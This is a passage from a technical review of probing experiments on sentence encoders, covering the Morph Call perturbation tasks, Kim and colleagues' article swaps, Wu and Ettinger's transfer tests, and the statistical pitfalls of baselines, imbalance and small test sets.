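Detecting removed stop-words works the same way, except that the probe has to give a high score to many different words. But stop-words make up a much larger share of the sentence than articles do. If six of sixteen words are stop-words, deleting them reduces their share from 0.375 to 0.

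### Why static vectors do worse on articles

Averaged static vectors score only 0.84 on English articles, even though the test seems easy, probably because real vectors have no entry reserved for articles. With a few hundred entries and thousands of words, no set of weights can give exactly 1 to the articles and exactly 0 to everything else, so the scores of the other words make it harder to detect whether an article was removed.

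An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a sentence has sixteen words, every article scores 1, and the other words' scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Removing two articles lowers the sentence's average score by 0.125. The random variation from the other words is about as large, so the AUC is only about 0.76. If the rule instead deletes six stop-words that each score 1, the difference grows to 0.375 and the AUC to about 0.98. The published scores of the static vectors follow this pattern, with 0.84 for English articles and 0.96 for English stop-words.

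The transformers are clearly better than averaged static vectors at detecting removed articles, by 0.08 to 0.14. This is the best evidence in the removal tasks that context matters. One likely reason is that an article also affects the vectors of neighbouring words, which partly offsets the dilution from averaging. But those vectors might only indicate that an article is nearby, not whether the noun requires one. An untrained transformer would be a useful comparison, since untrained networks did well on the SentEval tasks, but Morph Call does not include one.

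The results by layer are also consistent with a word-based cue. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the removal tasks were easiest in layers 3 to 8, whereas information about wrong inflections was mostly in layers 5 to 12. After they fine-tuned the encoders to label each word's part of speech, scores on article removal, already near the maximum, rose by up to 0.02. In German, the original encoders' scores peaked in the middle layers and then fell, but the fine-tuned encoders' scores kept rising towards the last layer. Labelling parts of speech requires separating articles from nouns and verbs, which should make the proportion of articles in a sentence easier to read from the final vectors. That would raise the score without any new information about missing articles.

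### Swapping articles instead of deleting them

The shortcut disappears, or at least weakens greatly, if the changed sentences also contain articles. In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) took sentences with several occurrences of "the" or several of "a" and, in half of them, replaced every "the" with "a" or "an", or the reverse. "The case is remarkable for the cooperation" becomes "a case is remarkable for a cooperation", which is syntactically well formed but odd. They needed sentences with several articles because swapping one usually left the sentence acceptable.

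A swap can produce a good sentence, so the script's label could be wrong. Three crowd workers therefore judged each sentence as natural, unnatural or neither, and Kim and colleagues kept it only if the majority agreed with the expected label. The labels thus reflect human judgment as well as what the script did, but the filtering also makes the dataset small, with 508 sentences.

The article task is one of four in which a classifier judges a single sentence or, in the sentence-boundary task, two stretches of text. The accuracies below are percentages, and guessing gives 50%.

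| Task | Change | Examples | Individual annotators | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | every "the" becomes "a", or the reverse | 508 | 86.0 | 57.8 |
| Question words | for example, "who" becomes "where" | 584 | 86.2 | 51.4 |
| Conjunctions | "and", "but" and "or" replace one another | 456 | 87.6 | 54.4 |
| Sentence boundary | the break between two sentences moves by a few words | 478 | 82.4 | 52.7 |

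The annotators' accuracy is partly a result of the filtering, so it is not a straightforward measure of the human ceiling. At least two of the three workers had to agree with the label for a sentence to be kept, so accuracy could not fall below 67%. On the article task, the workers were unanimous for 58.1% of the sentences. One worker disagreed on each of the other 41.9%, so many sentences were not clear-cut even after the filtering. Together, these figures give the reported accuracy of 86.0%.

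The untrained encoder is a recurrent network with random weights that receives trained word vectors. It scores 57.8% on articles, slightly better than guessing, even though the network has had no training. This could be because the two swaps are unevenly mixed, which would let a classifier beat guessing by looking only at which article occurs, just as unequal numbers of singular and plural subjects would. Kim and colleagues do not give a word-count baseline, which would have tested this directly.

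Kim and colleagues found that BERT did worse than the untrained encoder on articles and question words, but better than the annotators on conjunctions and sentence boundaries. Its low score on articles may partly reflect too little training data, since they fine-tuned all of BERT on about 400 sentences per task. Morph Call, which reports 0.97 for missing articles, trained a small probe on 7,770 sentences and left the encoder frozen. Because the methods differ this much, the two results don't show that BERT detects missing articles but not wrong ones.

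The suite's other five tasks test whether one sentence follows from another, and cover prepositions, comparatives, quantities, spatial expressions and negation. For example, "With a single jerk the man's head tore free" implies that it tore free "from a single jerk", but not "without a single jerk". For these tasks, the classifier trains on a large general collection of sentence pairs and not on the function-word examples, so it can't learn a shortcut specific to them.

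Language modelling was the best form of training on average across the nine tasks, but no form was best on every task. Training on inference helped with negation, while training on image captions gave worse results on prepositions than no training. Kim and colleagues suggest that networks learn the spatial sense of a word such as "below" from pictures, but not its use in "incomes below 125 percent". The caption-trained network was right on 7 of 11 spatial uses of "below" and none of the 6 abstract ones, while a network trained on inference was right on 7 of the spatial uses and 3 of the abstract ones. These numbers are tiny, but a task that tests whether a network can detect the deletion of "below" could not have revealed the difference.

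### What a fair article test would hold constant

Kim and colleagues' swaps keep the number of articles the same, but whether "the" or "a" is natural often depends on what the reader already knows, and a single sentence does not supply that. A test of whether an encoder represents the need for an article could use a firmer rule of English: a singular countable noun such as "dog" normally needs an article or a similar word, and a plural noun cannot take "a". Four sentences are enough to show the design:

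| | Intact | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| With an article | She saw a dog yesterday. | She saw a dogs yesterday. |
| Without an article | She saw dogs yesterday. | She saw dog yesterday. |

Each class has one sentence with "a" and one without, and one with "dog" and one with "dogs", and the two classes have the same total length. Neither the article nor the number of the noun is enough to identify the class, so the encoder has to combine them, as it must combine subject and verb in "The girls has". Mean pooling complicates this slightly, because each word has slightly more weight in a four-word sentence than in a five-word one. Replacing the missing article with "two" ("two dogs", "two dog") would make all four sentences the same length, but the test would no longer involve a deletion.

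Word pairs would still reveal some of the changes, since "a dogs" hardly ever occurs in normal text. The training and test sets should therefore use different nouns, and some sentences should have an adjective between the article and the noun, as in "a very large dogs". A baseline that counts word pairs would then show how much of the score they can explain.

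## Detecting a wrong subject number and other wrong inflections

Morph Call's six inflection tasks delete no words, so both classes have the same number of words and nearly the same vocabulary. As expected, counting words mostly helps much less. The encoders also score lower, between 0.51 and 0.86, but some of these scores are better evidence of grammatical knowledge than the 0.99 for detecting missing stop-words.

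### The six tasks

| Task | Languages | Changed sentence | What the rule did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject Number | English, French, German, Russian | The girls has either pink or brown. | "girl" became "girls" |
| Subject Case | Russian | Kak vas vidite situatsiyu v Rossii? ("How do you see the situation in Russia?") | "vy" (you), the form for subjects, became "vas", the form for objects |
| Predicate Number | English, French, German, Russian | It make a huge difference. | "makes" became "make" |
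| Predicate Gender | Russian | Dosug byla ves'ma odnoobrazen. ("The leisure was pretty monotonous.") | masculine "byl" (was) became feminine "byla" |
| Predicate Person | Russian | Ya poedesh' v Moskvu. ("I will go to Moscow.") | "poedu" (I will go) became "poedesh'" (you will go) |
| Deictic Word Number | English, German | Siehe zu diesen Technik auch. ("See also this technique.") | singular "dieser" (this) became plural "diesen" (these) |

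Mikhailov and colleagues produced the wrong forms with pymorphy2 for Russian and LemmInflect for English, two programs that return a word's other inflected forms. For French and German, they took the forms from tables in Wiktionary. They also wrote rules for each language to control the quality of the errors.

One wrong form can disagree with several words. In the Russian gender example, "byla" agrees with neither the masculine subject "dosug" nor the masculine adjective "odnoobrazen". In French, changing "La fille a" (the girl has) to "La filles a" makes the noun disagree with both its article and its verb. English uses "the" with both singular and plural nouns, so only the verb shows the error in "The girls has". A probe for French subject number can therefore succeed by detecting the mismatch between article and noun, without any information about the verb.

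### Why word counts should fail

Let x be 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and let y be the same for the verb. The label is 1 ("changed") when the two differ, which can be written as

label = x + y − 2xy.

A linear classifier on word counts can only add up separate scores for the words:

score = ax + by + c + (scores of the other words).

The label depends on the product xy, but the score has no xy term. This generalises the example of "The girls has" and the other three combinations of subject and verb, where the AUC was exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. The AUC is also 0.5 for longer sentences if the four combinations are equally common and the rest of the sentence is unrelated to the label. In a comparison of a random changed sentence with a random intact one, the remaining words are then as likely to raise the score of one as of the other.

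Accuracy would be a less strict measure than AUC here. A classifier that labels a sentence "changed" whenever x + y is above ½ has an accuracy of 75%, since it mislabels only one of the four combinations, "The girls have", but its AUC is 0.5. Logistic regression wouldn't find this classifier, because on balanced data its loss is lowest when the weights are zero.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defines competency problems as tasks in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries information about the label. The paper argues that language understanding should always be tested with such tasks, because meaning comes from how words combine. Agreement is a natural example, but only when the data are balanced.

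### How an imbalance lets word counts back in

Suppose that a share p of the original sentences have a singular subject, and the rule changes the subject's number in all of them. Within each class, the combinations then have these shares:

| | Intact | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, singular verb | p | – |
| Plural subject, plural verb | 1 − p | – |
| Plural subject, singular verb | – | p |
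| Singular subject, plural verb | – | 1 − p |

The verb alone is uninformative, because singular verbs have the share p in both classes. But plural subjects make up p of the changed sentences and only 1 − p of the intact ones. Consider a classifier that gives plural subjects a higher score. It ranks a changed sentence above an intact one with probability p², and the two tie with probability 2p(1 − p). Since a tie counts as half,

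AUC = p² + p(1 − p) = p.

Also scoring the verb doesn't help, because it breaks half of the ties correctly and half wrongly. With 70% singular subjects, as in the earlier example, the AUC is 0.70.

Word frequency is also a cue in the other tasks. "This" is more common than "these" in most English text, so after the swap, a sentence with "these" is more likely to have been changed. Averaged static vectors reach 0.70 on the English demonstratives but contain no information about which words are next to each other, so most of that score must come from how common the individual words are in each class.

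The effect can be larger with three grammatical persons. Suppose that 80% of the verbs are in the third person, 10% are in the first and 10% are in the second, and that the rule picks one of the two wrong persons at random. Then 90% of the changed verbs are in the first or second person, compared with 20% of the intact ones, and a classifier that only checks for those two persons gets an AUC of 0.85. These shares are invented, but they show how character counts could reach 0.81 on Russian predicate person. Character counts can pick up person directly from the last few letters of Russian verbs.

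A larger dataset doesn't remove such an imbalance. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector who rejects a fraction r of the sentences that contain a certain word and have one of two labels. The word then occurs with the other label in 1/(2 − r) of cases, so rejecting half of those sentences raises that label's share from 50% to 67%. As the dataset grows, the observed share approaches 67%.

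To find such words, Gardner and colleagues test whether a word's share p̂ under one label differs from 0.5 by more than chance, using

z = (p̂ − 0.5)/√(0.25/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs. If "these" occurs 100 times and 70 of those are in changed sentences, z is 4, which chance would almost never produce. A designer could run this test on every word before training a probe, with a stricter threshold to allow for the many words tested.

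Gardner and colleagues also studied how small edits affect these correlations between words and labels, and they recommend edits that reverse the label about half the time. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations stayed about as strong as before. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits reversed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and most of the correlations disappeared. They present the recommendation as a guideline because its derivation assumes that features are independent, which is unrealistic for language.

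A Morph Call rule reverses the label every time. The simplest remedy is to start with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so that p is 0.5. Another is to add intact sentences in which both the subject and the verb have changed number, such as "The girls have" from "The girl has".

Counting word sequences is another way around the limit. Morph Call's count baselines do this, so they can learn that "it make" or "diesen Technik" suggests an error. In effect, this adds the missing xy term when the two words are close together. It works best for frequent words such as pronouns, because the same sequence has to appear in the training data. It fails when other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The girls in the last row of the photograph has".

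### When the "wrong" form is correct

Most English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, as do modal verbs such as "can" and "will". Changing the subject's number can therefore leave a sentence grammatical, as with "The girls slept", which was labelled "changed". Even a perfect error detector can't recognise such changes.

Suppose that a share q of the changed sentences are grammatical. A perfect detector ranks the other changed sentences above all the intact ones, but it can only guess about this share. Its AUC is

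(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

With 40% grammatical sentences, the highest fair score would be 0.80. (Some past-tense sentences do become wrong, but for another reason. "A girls slept" is wrong because of the article.)

Morph Call's rules probably filter out many of these cases, since the English dataset for subject number has only 589 sentences, compared with 15,784 for stop-word removal. Pronoun subjects such as "it" may also explain part of the loss, because a program that inflects nouns doesn't turn "it" into "they". The Predicate Number task can keep those sentences, and its English dataset has 1,397 sentences.

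Past-tense verbs cause less trouble in Russian, where they show number and gender, but case causes a similar problem. The noun "stol" (table) has the same form as a subject and as a direct object, so swapping the two cases leaves the sentence unchanged. A rule for Subject Case has to choose another case or skip such nouns.

### The scores beside the baselines

The table compares XLM-R, generally the best of the four encoders, with the best of the five baselines on each task, and is sorted by the margin between them. For English subject number, the margin is measured from 0.5, the score expected from guessing, because all five baselines score lower than that.

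| Task | XLM-R | Best baseline | Margin | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject Number, Russian | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 1,165 |
| Subject Case, Russian | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 2,346 |
| Subject Number, German | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1,009 |
| Subject Number, French | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 153 |
| Predicate Number, Russian | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 897 |
| Predicate Number, German | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 4,375 |
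| Predicate Gender, Russian | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 553 |
| Predicate Number, French | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 356 |
| Predicate Number, English | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 142 |
| Predicate Person, Russian | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 646 |
| Deictic Word Number, German | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 601 |
| Subject Number, English | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 60 |

Mikhailov and colleagues give no encoder scores for the English demonstratives, where the best baseline reaches 0.77.

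Russian predicate person has the highest raw score, but when tasks are ranked by margin, it drops to tenth and Russian subject number rises to first. Margins slightly favour tasks with low baselines, which leave more room for improvement. But XLM-R also closes a larger share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on Russian subject number (almost half) than on Russian predicate person (about a quarter).

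The 0.73 for German demonstratives is almost no evidence that the encoder captures context, because word-piece counts alone reach 0.72. The 0.76 for Russian subject number is much better evidence, because it shows that the encoder's sentence vectors contain information about the error that the probe could not get from local word sequences in its own training data. That information may be a general representation of agreement, but it could also be only a sign that a word combination is rare, since XLM-R was pre-trained on vastly more text than the probe's few thousand sentences.

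The number of a single word is much easier to detect than a mismatch in number. Ács and colleagues trained small neural probes on the vectors of individual, correctly inflected words, with 2,000 training sentences per task and no target word shared between training and test. With XLM-R, the probes identified the number of nouns with an average accuracy of 95.1% and that of verbs with 97.0%. With static fastText vectors, they reached 90.1% and 95.2%, so noun number and verb number are both easy to recover even without context. The Morph Call probe has to detect whether the two match, using an average over the whole sentence.

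The four encoders' scores also differ more on the inflection tasks than on the removal tasks, where they are all within 0.02 of each other. Outside English, DistilBERT scores 0.01 to 0.08 below M-BERT, the model it was trained to imitate. Mikhailov and colleagues describe the distilled models as comparable to their teachers, which is true for the removal tasks but slightly overstates their performance on the inflection tasks.

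### How much the low English score means

The AUC of 0.51 is only weak evidence that XLM-R fails to detect a wrong subject number in English, because the probe had just 471 training sentences and 60 test sentences, compared with 9,293 and 1,165 for Russian.

For a probe that is only guessing, the standard error of the AUC depends on the numbers of changed and intact test sentences, m and n:

standard error = √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)).

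With 30 sentences in each class, the standard error is √(61/10,800), or about 0.075, so the score of 0.51 is compatible with true values from about 0.36 to 0.66. For the Russian task, the same formula gives 0.017, so chance can't explain a score of 0.76.

The English baselines show how noisy the scores are. They score 0.43, 0.35, 0.37, 0.43 and 0.40, all below chance, and the lowest is two standard errors below 0.5. These results are not independent because the baselines share the same 60 test sentences, so an unlucky selection could lower all five.

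Reversing the answers of a classifier that scores 0.35 would give 0.65, but that result is legitimate only if the training data show that the answers need reversing. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* describes the same problem in weather-based forecasts. Performance was well above chance on the training data but below chance on the test data, so nobody could have known in advance to reverse the predictions. The paper treats such scores as a lack of predictive skill and notes that they occur when samples are small and effects are weak.

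The amount of data a probing experiment needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *On the data requirements of probing* by running SentEval tasks on samples of different sizes. They asked how often a statistical test would detect a difference between two probes, and considered a detection rate of 80% sufficient.

- On bigram shift, they compared BERT with a copy that they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. The accuracies differed by about 13 points, and 1,024 training and 256 test sentences were enough.
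- On verb tense, BERT and averaged static vectors usually differed by 3 to 5 points. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small, but 4,096, with 16,384 for training, were enough.
- On bigram shift with BERT, a linear probe and a small neural network differed by only one or two points, and even 16,384 test sentences could not reliably separate them.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula that uses a pilot study to estimate how many training sentences are needed. Its estimates are very cautious, ranging from 17,000 to 50,000 sentences for the damaged copy of BERT.

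Their results are for accuracy, so they are only a rough guide to AUCs. Even so, 60 test sentences are far too few to establish anything but a huge difference. The Russian and German datasets for subject number are large enough to establish margins of 0.21 and 0.15, but the 601 test sentences for German demonstratives are too few to establish a margin of 0.01.

Lack of training data probably contributes to the low English score too. M-BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so a linear probe has more weights than there are English training sentences (471). It can fit those sentences almost perfectly without finding a pattern that applies to new ones. But training set size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. XLM-R scores 0.71 on the French task, which has only 1,219 training sentences, and 0.59 on English predicate number, which has 1,115. The French task may be easier because French articles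 often clash with the altered noun. Training the Russian probe on a random 471 sentences would show how much of the difference between English and Russian is due to training set size.

### Were near-identical sentences split between training and test?

Some scores below 0.5 are too low to be noise and must have a systematic cause. On German predicate number, the two word-piece baselines score 0.39 and 0.38 on 4,375 test sentences. The standard error is about 0.009, so both scores are more than ten standard errors below chance.

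One hypothesis is that some sentences were in the training set while their changed versions were in the test set, or the reverse. If "It makes a huge difference" is in the training set with the label "intact", the classifier learns to associate "huge" and "difference" with intact sentences. If "It make a huge difference" is in the test set, those words then bias the classifier towards the wrong label. In a random 80/10/10 split of individual sentences, about 80% of test sentences would have their other version in the training set, always with the opposite label.

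The German baseline scores fit this explanation. Word-piece counts have a separate entry for each of many thousands of pieces and sequences, which makes it easy to memorise individual sentences. Averaged static vectors have only a few hundred entries and score 0.68 on the same task. The French results are similar, with 0.49 or less for word-piece counts and 0.68 for static vectors. If a simple imbalance between singular and plural verbs lets static vectors reach 0.68, word-piece counts should benefit from it too, unless something else lowers their scores.

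The sizes of the datasets are consistent with split twins but don't prove them. If every part contained only complete pairs, its size would be even. The Russian training set for subject number has 9,293 sentences and the English one has 471, so each contains at least one sentence without its twin. But that twin may simply be missing from the data. The three English parts add up to 589, also an odd number, so at least one sentence there has no twin anywhere. (The part sizes are a better guide than the published totals. The German parts for subject number add up to 7,725, while the printed total is 6,005.)

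The hypothesis would be easy to test by keeping both sentences of each pair in the same part of the data and retraining the baselines. If the German word-piece counts rose from 0.38 to 0.5 or more, split pairs would be the likely cause. The encoders' scores might also rise, because a sentence vector also reflects the topic, and a probe can memorise topics. The true margins could therefore be larger or smaller than the published ones.

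### Where in the network the errors are detectable

Wrong inflections are easiest to detect in somewhat later layers than missing words are, probably because an encoder has to combine information from two words before a probe can find a mismatch in the average. But the range for inflections is layers 5 to 12, two-thirds of a 12-layer network, so it doesn't locate the information very precisely.

Mikhailov and colleagues also looked at individual neurons, the single entries in the vectors. They joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector and trained a linear classifier on it, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. They then ranked the neurons by weight and counted how many of the top 20% came from each layer.

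For Russian subject case, most of the top neurons were in layers 6 to 11 of M-BERT, 5 to 12 of XLM-R, 4 to 8 of MiniLM and 3 to 5 of the six-layer DistilBERT. The top neurons for subject number in Russian, German and French were distributed similarly. For Russian predicate gender, they were spread over all layers in three of the encoders but concentrated in layers 6 to 11 in XLM-R.

In English, the top neurons for subject number were spread over all layers. Mikhailov and colleagues connect this with English's simpler morphology and see a general contrast between English and the other three languages. The subject-number task is poor evidence for that contrast, because the English probes scored between 0.51 and 0.53, close to chance. Even a classifier that has learned nothing useful gives some neurons larger weights than others, and those neurons would be scattered over the layers more or less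 at random.

A separate count, from ordinary diagnostic tasks, suggests that person and case involve more neurons than number and gender. DistilBERT needed about 1,000 neurons for German case and somewhat fewer than 1,500 for Russian case. The difference may be partly because a classifier tends to use more neurons when it must separate more classes, and German case has four values while grammatical number has two.

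### The effect of part-of-speech training

Part-of-speech training slightly raised the scores on article removal, but it hardly requires an encoder to preserve number, since "girl" and "girls" are both nouns and "make" and "makes" are both verbs. After this training, the encoders labelled parts of speech with 95 to 99% accuracy.

The scores on the inflection tasks changed by at most 0.07. On the tasks with a wrong subject, 14 of the 20 scores rose and 4 fell, while on those with a wrong predicate, only 3 of 24 rose and 12 fell. This difference has no obvious explanation and may not hold for other encoders, since most of the overall fall comes from MiniLM. The largest rise, M-BERT's from 0.51 to 0.57 on English subject number, is well within the sampling error.

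MiniLM's score fell the most on French predicate number, from 0.71 to 0.64, and the decline affected layers 5 to 12. On the same task, M-BERT got worse in layers 6 to 11 and XLM-R only in layers 7, 11 and 12. Fine-tuning also concentrated the top neurons for some tasks in fewer layers. For Russian predicate gender, XLM-R's top neurons moved from layers 6–11 to layers 6–9, while its score stayed at 0.71.

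Fine-tuning lowered scores much more on another group of Morph Call tasks. In these tasks, a mask symbol replaces a word, and the probe must predict from the vector at that position whether the hidden word has a certain grammatical category. For number in Russian, M-BERT's score fell from 0.71 to 0.50. The ordinary text used for part-of-speech training contains no mask symbols, so nothing in that training would preserve what the encoder infers about a hidden word. In the perturbation tasks all the words are visible, which may be why their scores changed so little.

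## Keeping the words constant and testing transfer between kinds of error

If a rule only reorders words, the changed and intact sentences contain exactly the same words. This removes the frequency cues that helped Morph Call's baselines. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, built three such tasks and a fourth that changes only verb forms. They then tested whether a probe trained on one kind of error can detect another, as it should if sentence vectors contain a general sign that something is wrong.

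### The four changes

The examples all come from "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike."

| Task | What the rule does | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mod-Noun | swaps a noun and its modifier | A man wearing a scarf yellow rides a bike. |
| Verb-Ob | swaps the verb and its object | A man wearing a yellow scarf a bike rides. |
| SubN-ObN | swaps the subject noun and the object noun | A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man. |
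| Agree-Shift | changes the number of the verb | A man wearing a yellow scarf ride a bike. |

Mod-Noun and Verb-Ob both swap adjacent parts of a sentence, as bigram shift does, but they choose grammatical units instead of random words. They also work on phrases of different sizes. Mod-Noun swaps parts of a noun phrase, such as "yellow" and "scarf", while Verb-Ob swaps parts of a verb phrase, such as "rides" and "a bike".

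The rules change every instance of a structure in a sentence. If they changed only one, a sentence could contain both "scarf yellow" and "red hat", and a probe could detect the inconsistency instead of the error. Sentences average 1.7 changes in Mod-Noun and 2.0 in Verb-Ob and Agree-Shift. SubN-ObN always makes one change because it applies only to the main clause. Wu and Ettinger also tried a single change per sentence in the other tasks and got the same basic pattern of results.

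The sentences come from MultiNLI, a large dataset for training systems to judge inferences. Each task has about 71,000 sentences for training and 8,900 each for validation and testing. A sentence and its altered version are always in the same split, which rules out the problem that may have pushed some of Morph Call's baselines below chance.

### Why the baseline scores exactly 50%

Because the lexical baseline averages static word vectors, a sentence with "yellow scarf" has the same vector as its reordered copy with "scarf yellow". Any classifier must give both the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Since the test set contains only complete pairs, the accuracy is exactly 50%, even for a non-linear probe. The baseline scored 50.0% on all three reordering tasks, which confirms that the script changed only the word order.

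The control comes from earlier work by Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018). *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* generated sentences from 14 nouns and verbs and trained probes to tell, for example, whether the professor is the one helping in "the student was helped by the professor". Averaged static vectors scored 51.3%, so the probes could learn almost nothing from the words alone. In an older task without this control, where probes had to predict which of two words came first, averaged vectors had reached 70%. Those vectors contained no information about the order of words in the sentence, but a probe can learn that some words usually come before others.

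The same guarantee doesn't hold for Agree-Shift, because the changed sentence contains "ride" instead of "rides". Its baseline scored 56.5%. The original sentences have 1.044 plural verb forms for every singular one, which accounts for only about one point above chance. The rest probably comes from individual verbs whose two forms differ in frequency, as "this" and "these" do in Morph Call.

Wu and Ettinger used a small neural network with one hidden layer as their probe, so the limit on linear probes in agreement tasks doesn't apply. In principle, the network could detect a plural noun and a singular verb in the same sentence. But logistic regression reached 55.3% on the averaged vectors, so the hidden layer added little.

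### Which encoders detect which changes

Skip-thoughts, InferSent and GenSen are recurrent networks. Skip-thoughts was trained to produce the sentences before and after a given one, InferSent to classify inferences, and GenSen on both tasks plus translation and parsing. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, used here in their large versions with mean pooling over the last layer. None of the five is current, and *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) describes how the field has since extended its training methods to large text-generating models.

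The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Year | Mod-Noun | Verb-Ob | SubN-ObN | Agree-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged static vectors | 2014 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Skip-thoughts | 2015 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 75.7 |
| InferSent | 2017 | 50.7 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 73.2 |
| GenSen | 2018 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| BERT | 2018 | 83.5 | 93.6 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 87.5 | 95.3 | 85.9 | 92.3 |

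InferSent's vectors contain some of the relevant information, because logistic regression reached 56.5% and 57.6% on them, while a network with a hidden layer scored only 50.0% and 50.7%. Such a network can closely approximate any linear rule, so its training must have failed to find one that existed.

Every encoder did better on Verb-Ob than on Mod-Noun. Wu and Ettinger suggest that errors in larger phrases may be easier to encode. However, Verb-Ob also moves more words and often leaves a verb at the end of the sentence, which is a simple position cue. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

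SubN-ObN was the hardest task for all five encoders. "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man" breaks no rule of English grammar, so detecting the change requires knowledge about bikes and men. Some swaps produce normal sentences. Wu and Ettinger expect few of these because most of their sentences are long enough for the context to reveal the swap. They have no human scores to confirm this. They also don't describe checking that the two nouns have the same number. Without that check, "The girl rides horses" becomes "The horses rides girl", and the probe can use the agreement error instead.

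An English error may be correct in another language, as French normally puts "yellow" after "scarf". Wu and Ettinger therefore compared an English-only version of another encoder, the Universal Sentence Encoder, with versions trained on English plus French or German. On Mod-Noun, the English-French version scored 57.5%, slightly above the English-only version's 54.9%, and the English-German version scored 59.1%. On agreement, both bilingual versions scored more than five points higher than the English-only one. Training on French word order evidently did not make the English error harder to detect.

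### The transfer test

A probe could score well on Mod-Noun because the vector encodes a specific trace, such as an adjective following its noun, or a general sign of error that any mistake would produce. Training a probe on one kind of error and testing it on another can tell these apart. A probe that relies on adjective position should fail to detect the error in "A man ride a bike", whereas one that relies on a general sign should still work.

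The table shows two accuracies for each encoder and task. The first is from a probe trained on the same error, and the second is the best result from a probe trained on one of the other three. (The second figures follow from the differences that Wu and Ettinger report. They give no exact transfer figures for RoBERTa, but it also transferred on all four tasks.)

| Encoder | Mod-Noun | Verb-Ob | SubN-ObN | Agree-Shift |
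|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-thoughts | 71.8 → 54.1 | 87.1 → 57.0 | 59.0 → 51.8 | 75.7 → 55.3 |
| InferSent | 50.7 → 50.0 | 72.6 → 54.6 | 50.0 → 50.4 | 73.2 → 54.4 |
| GenSen | 80.1 → 57.3 | 87.8 → 58.2 | 62.3 → 53.2 | 74.7 → 53.3 |
| BERT | 83.5 → 74.1 | 93.6 → 84.5 | 81.2 → 72.5 | 87.5 → 70.3 |

The recurrent encoders fell to about chance, although GenSen's 58.2% is too far above 50% to be noise in a test set of this size. BERT lost about nine points on each reordering task and 17 on agreement, so its vectors seem to contain both a general sign of error and traces specific to each kind. The transfer figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of three.

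BERT's 70.3% on agreement is the most informative result in the table. The other three tasks change word order and leave every verb form unchanged, so nothing specific to a swap could help the probe detect "ride" in place of "rides".

Transfer between similar errors is much weaker evidence of a general sign of error than transfer between different ones. Wu and Ettinger also trained probes on the three SentEval detection tasks. With GenSen, the best of these probes scored about 63% on both Mod-Noun and Verb-Ob, but only 52% on the other two tasks. Bigram shift was usually the best training task for Mod-Noun and Verb-Ob. Like them, it swaps neighbouring words, so a probe can transfer from it without detecting any general sign of error.

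Another source was CoLA, a collection of sentences that experts have judged acceptable or unacceptable. It transferred about as well as the SentEval tasks or better, despite being much smaller, perhaps because it contains many kinds of error. But variety alone wasn't enough to improve transfer. When Wu and Ettinger trained a probe on three of their own tasks together, with the same total number of sentences, BERT's results changed by less than one point.

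### Why accuracy can understate transfer

A probe can correctly rank sentences with a new kind of error against intact ones and still score 50%, because accuracy depends on the cut-off it learned from the old kind. Suppose sentence vectors have three entries. The first rises with any error, the second only with a swapped modifier, and the third only with a wrong verb.

- Intact: (0, 0, 0)
- Swapped modifier: (1, 2, 0)
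- Wrong verb: (1, 0, 2)

A probe trained on swapped modifiers might learn the weights (1, 2, 0). Intact sentences then score 0 and swapped ones score 5, with the cut-off at 2.5. A sentence with a wrong verb scores 1, so the probe classifies it as intact. Accuracy on the wrong-verb test is 50%, but the AUC is 1.0 because every sentence with a wrong verb scores higher than every intact one.

Wu and Ettinger report only accuracy, so the recurrent encoders may contain more information about errors in general than their transfer scores suggest. The AUC for the same probes would settle this.

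The cut-off also matters for an apparently contrary result. In *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on individual word vectors to find verbs that disagree with their subjects. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. BERT reached 0.89 on agreement, but the BERT and ELECTRA probes averaged only 0.04 on other kinds of error in learners' essays.

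Nearly all words in the training sentences were correct, so those probes had learned to label few words as errors. A weak signal shared by different kinds of error could raise the score of a misused preposition without lifting it over the cut-off. The 0.04 therefore shows that the probes' decisions were specific to agreement, but it does not rule out shared information in the vectors. Even for agreement, the result depended on the training data, and BERT's score fell to 0.73 when the same number of training sentences came from Wikipedia edits instead of learners' essays.

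Results from newer language models are mixed. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found that probes transferred broadly between grammatical phenomena in most of the 25 models tested, though they were more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, split models' internal activity into many features and found none that responded consistently to all categories of violation. Both findings can be true because a linear probe can add up several features that each respond to some errors.

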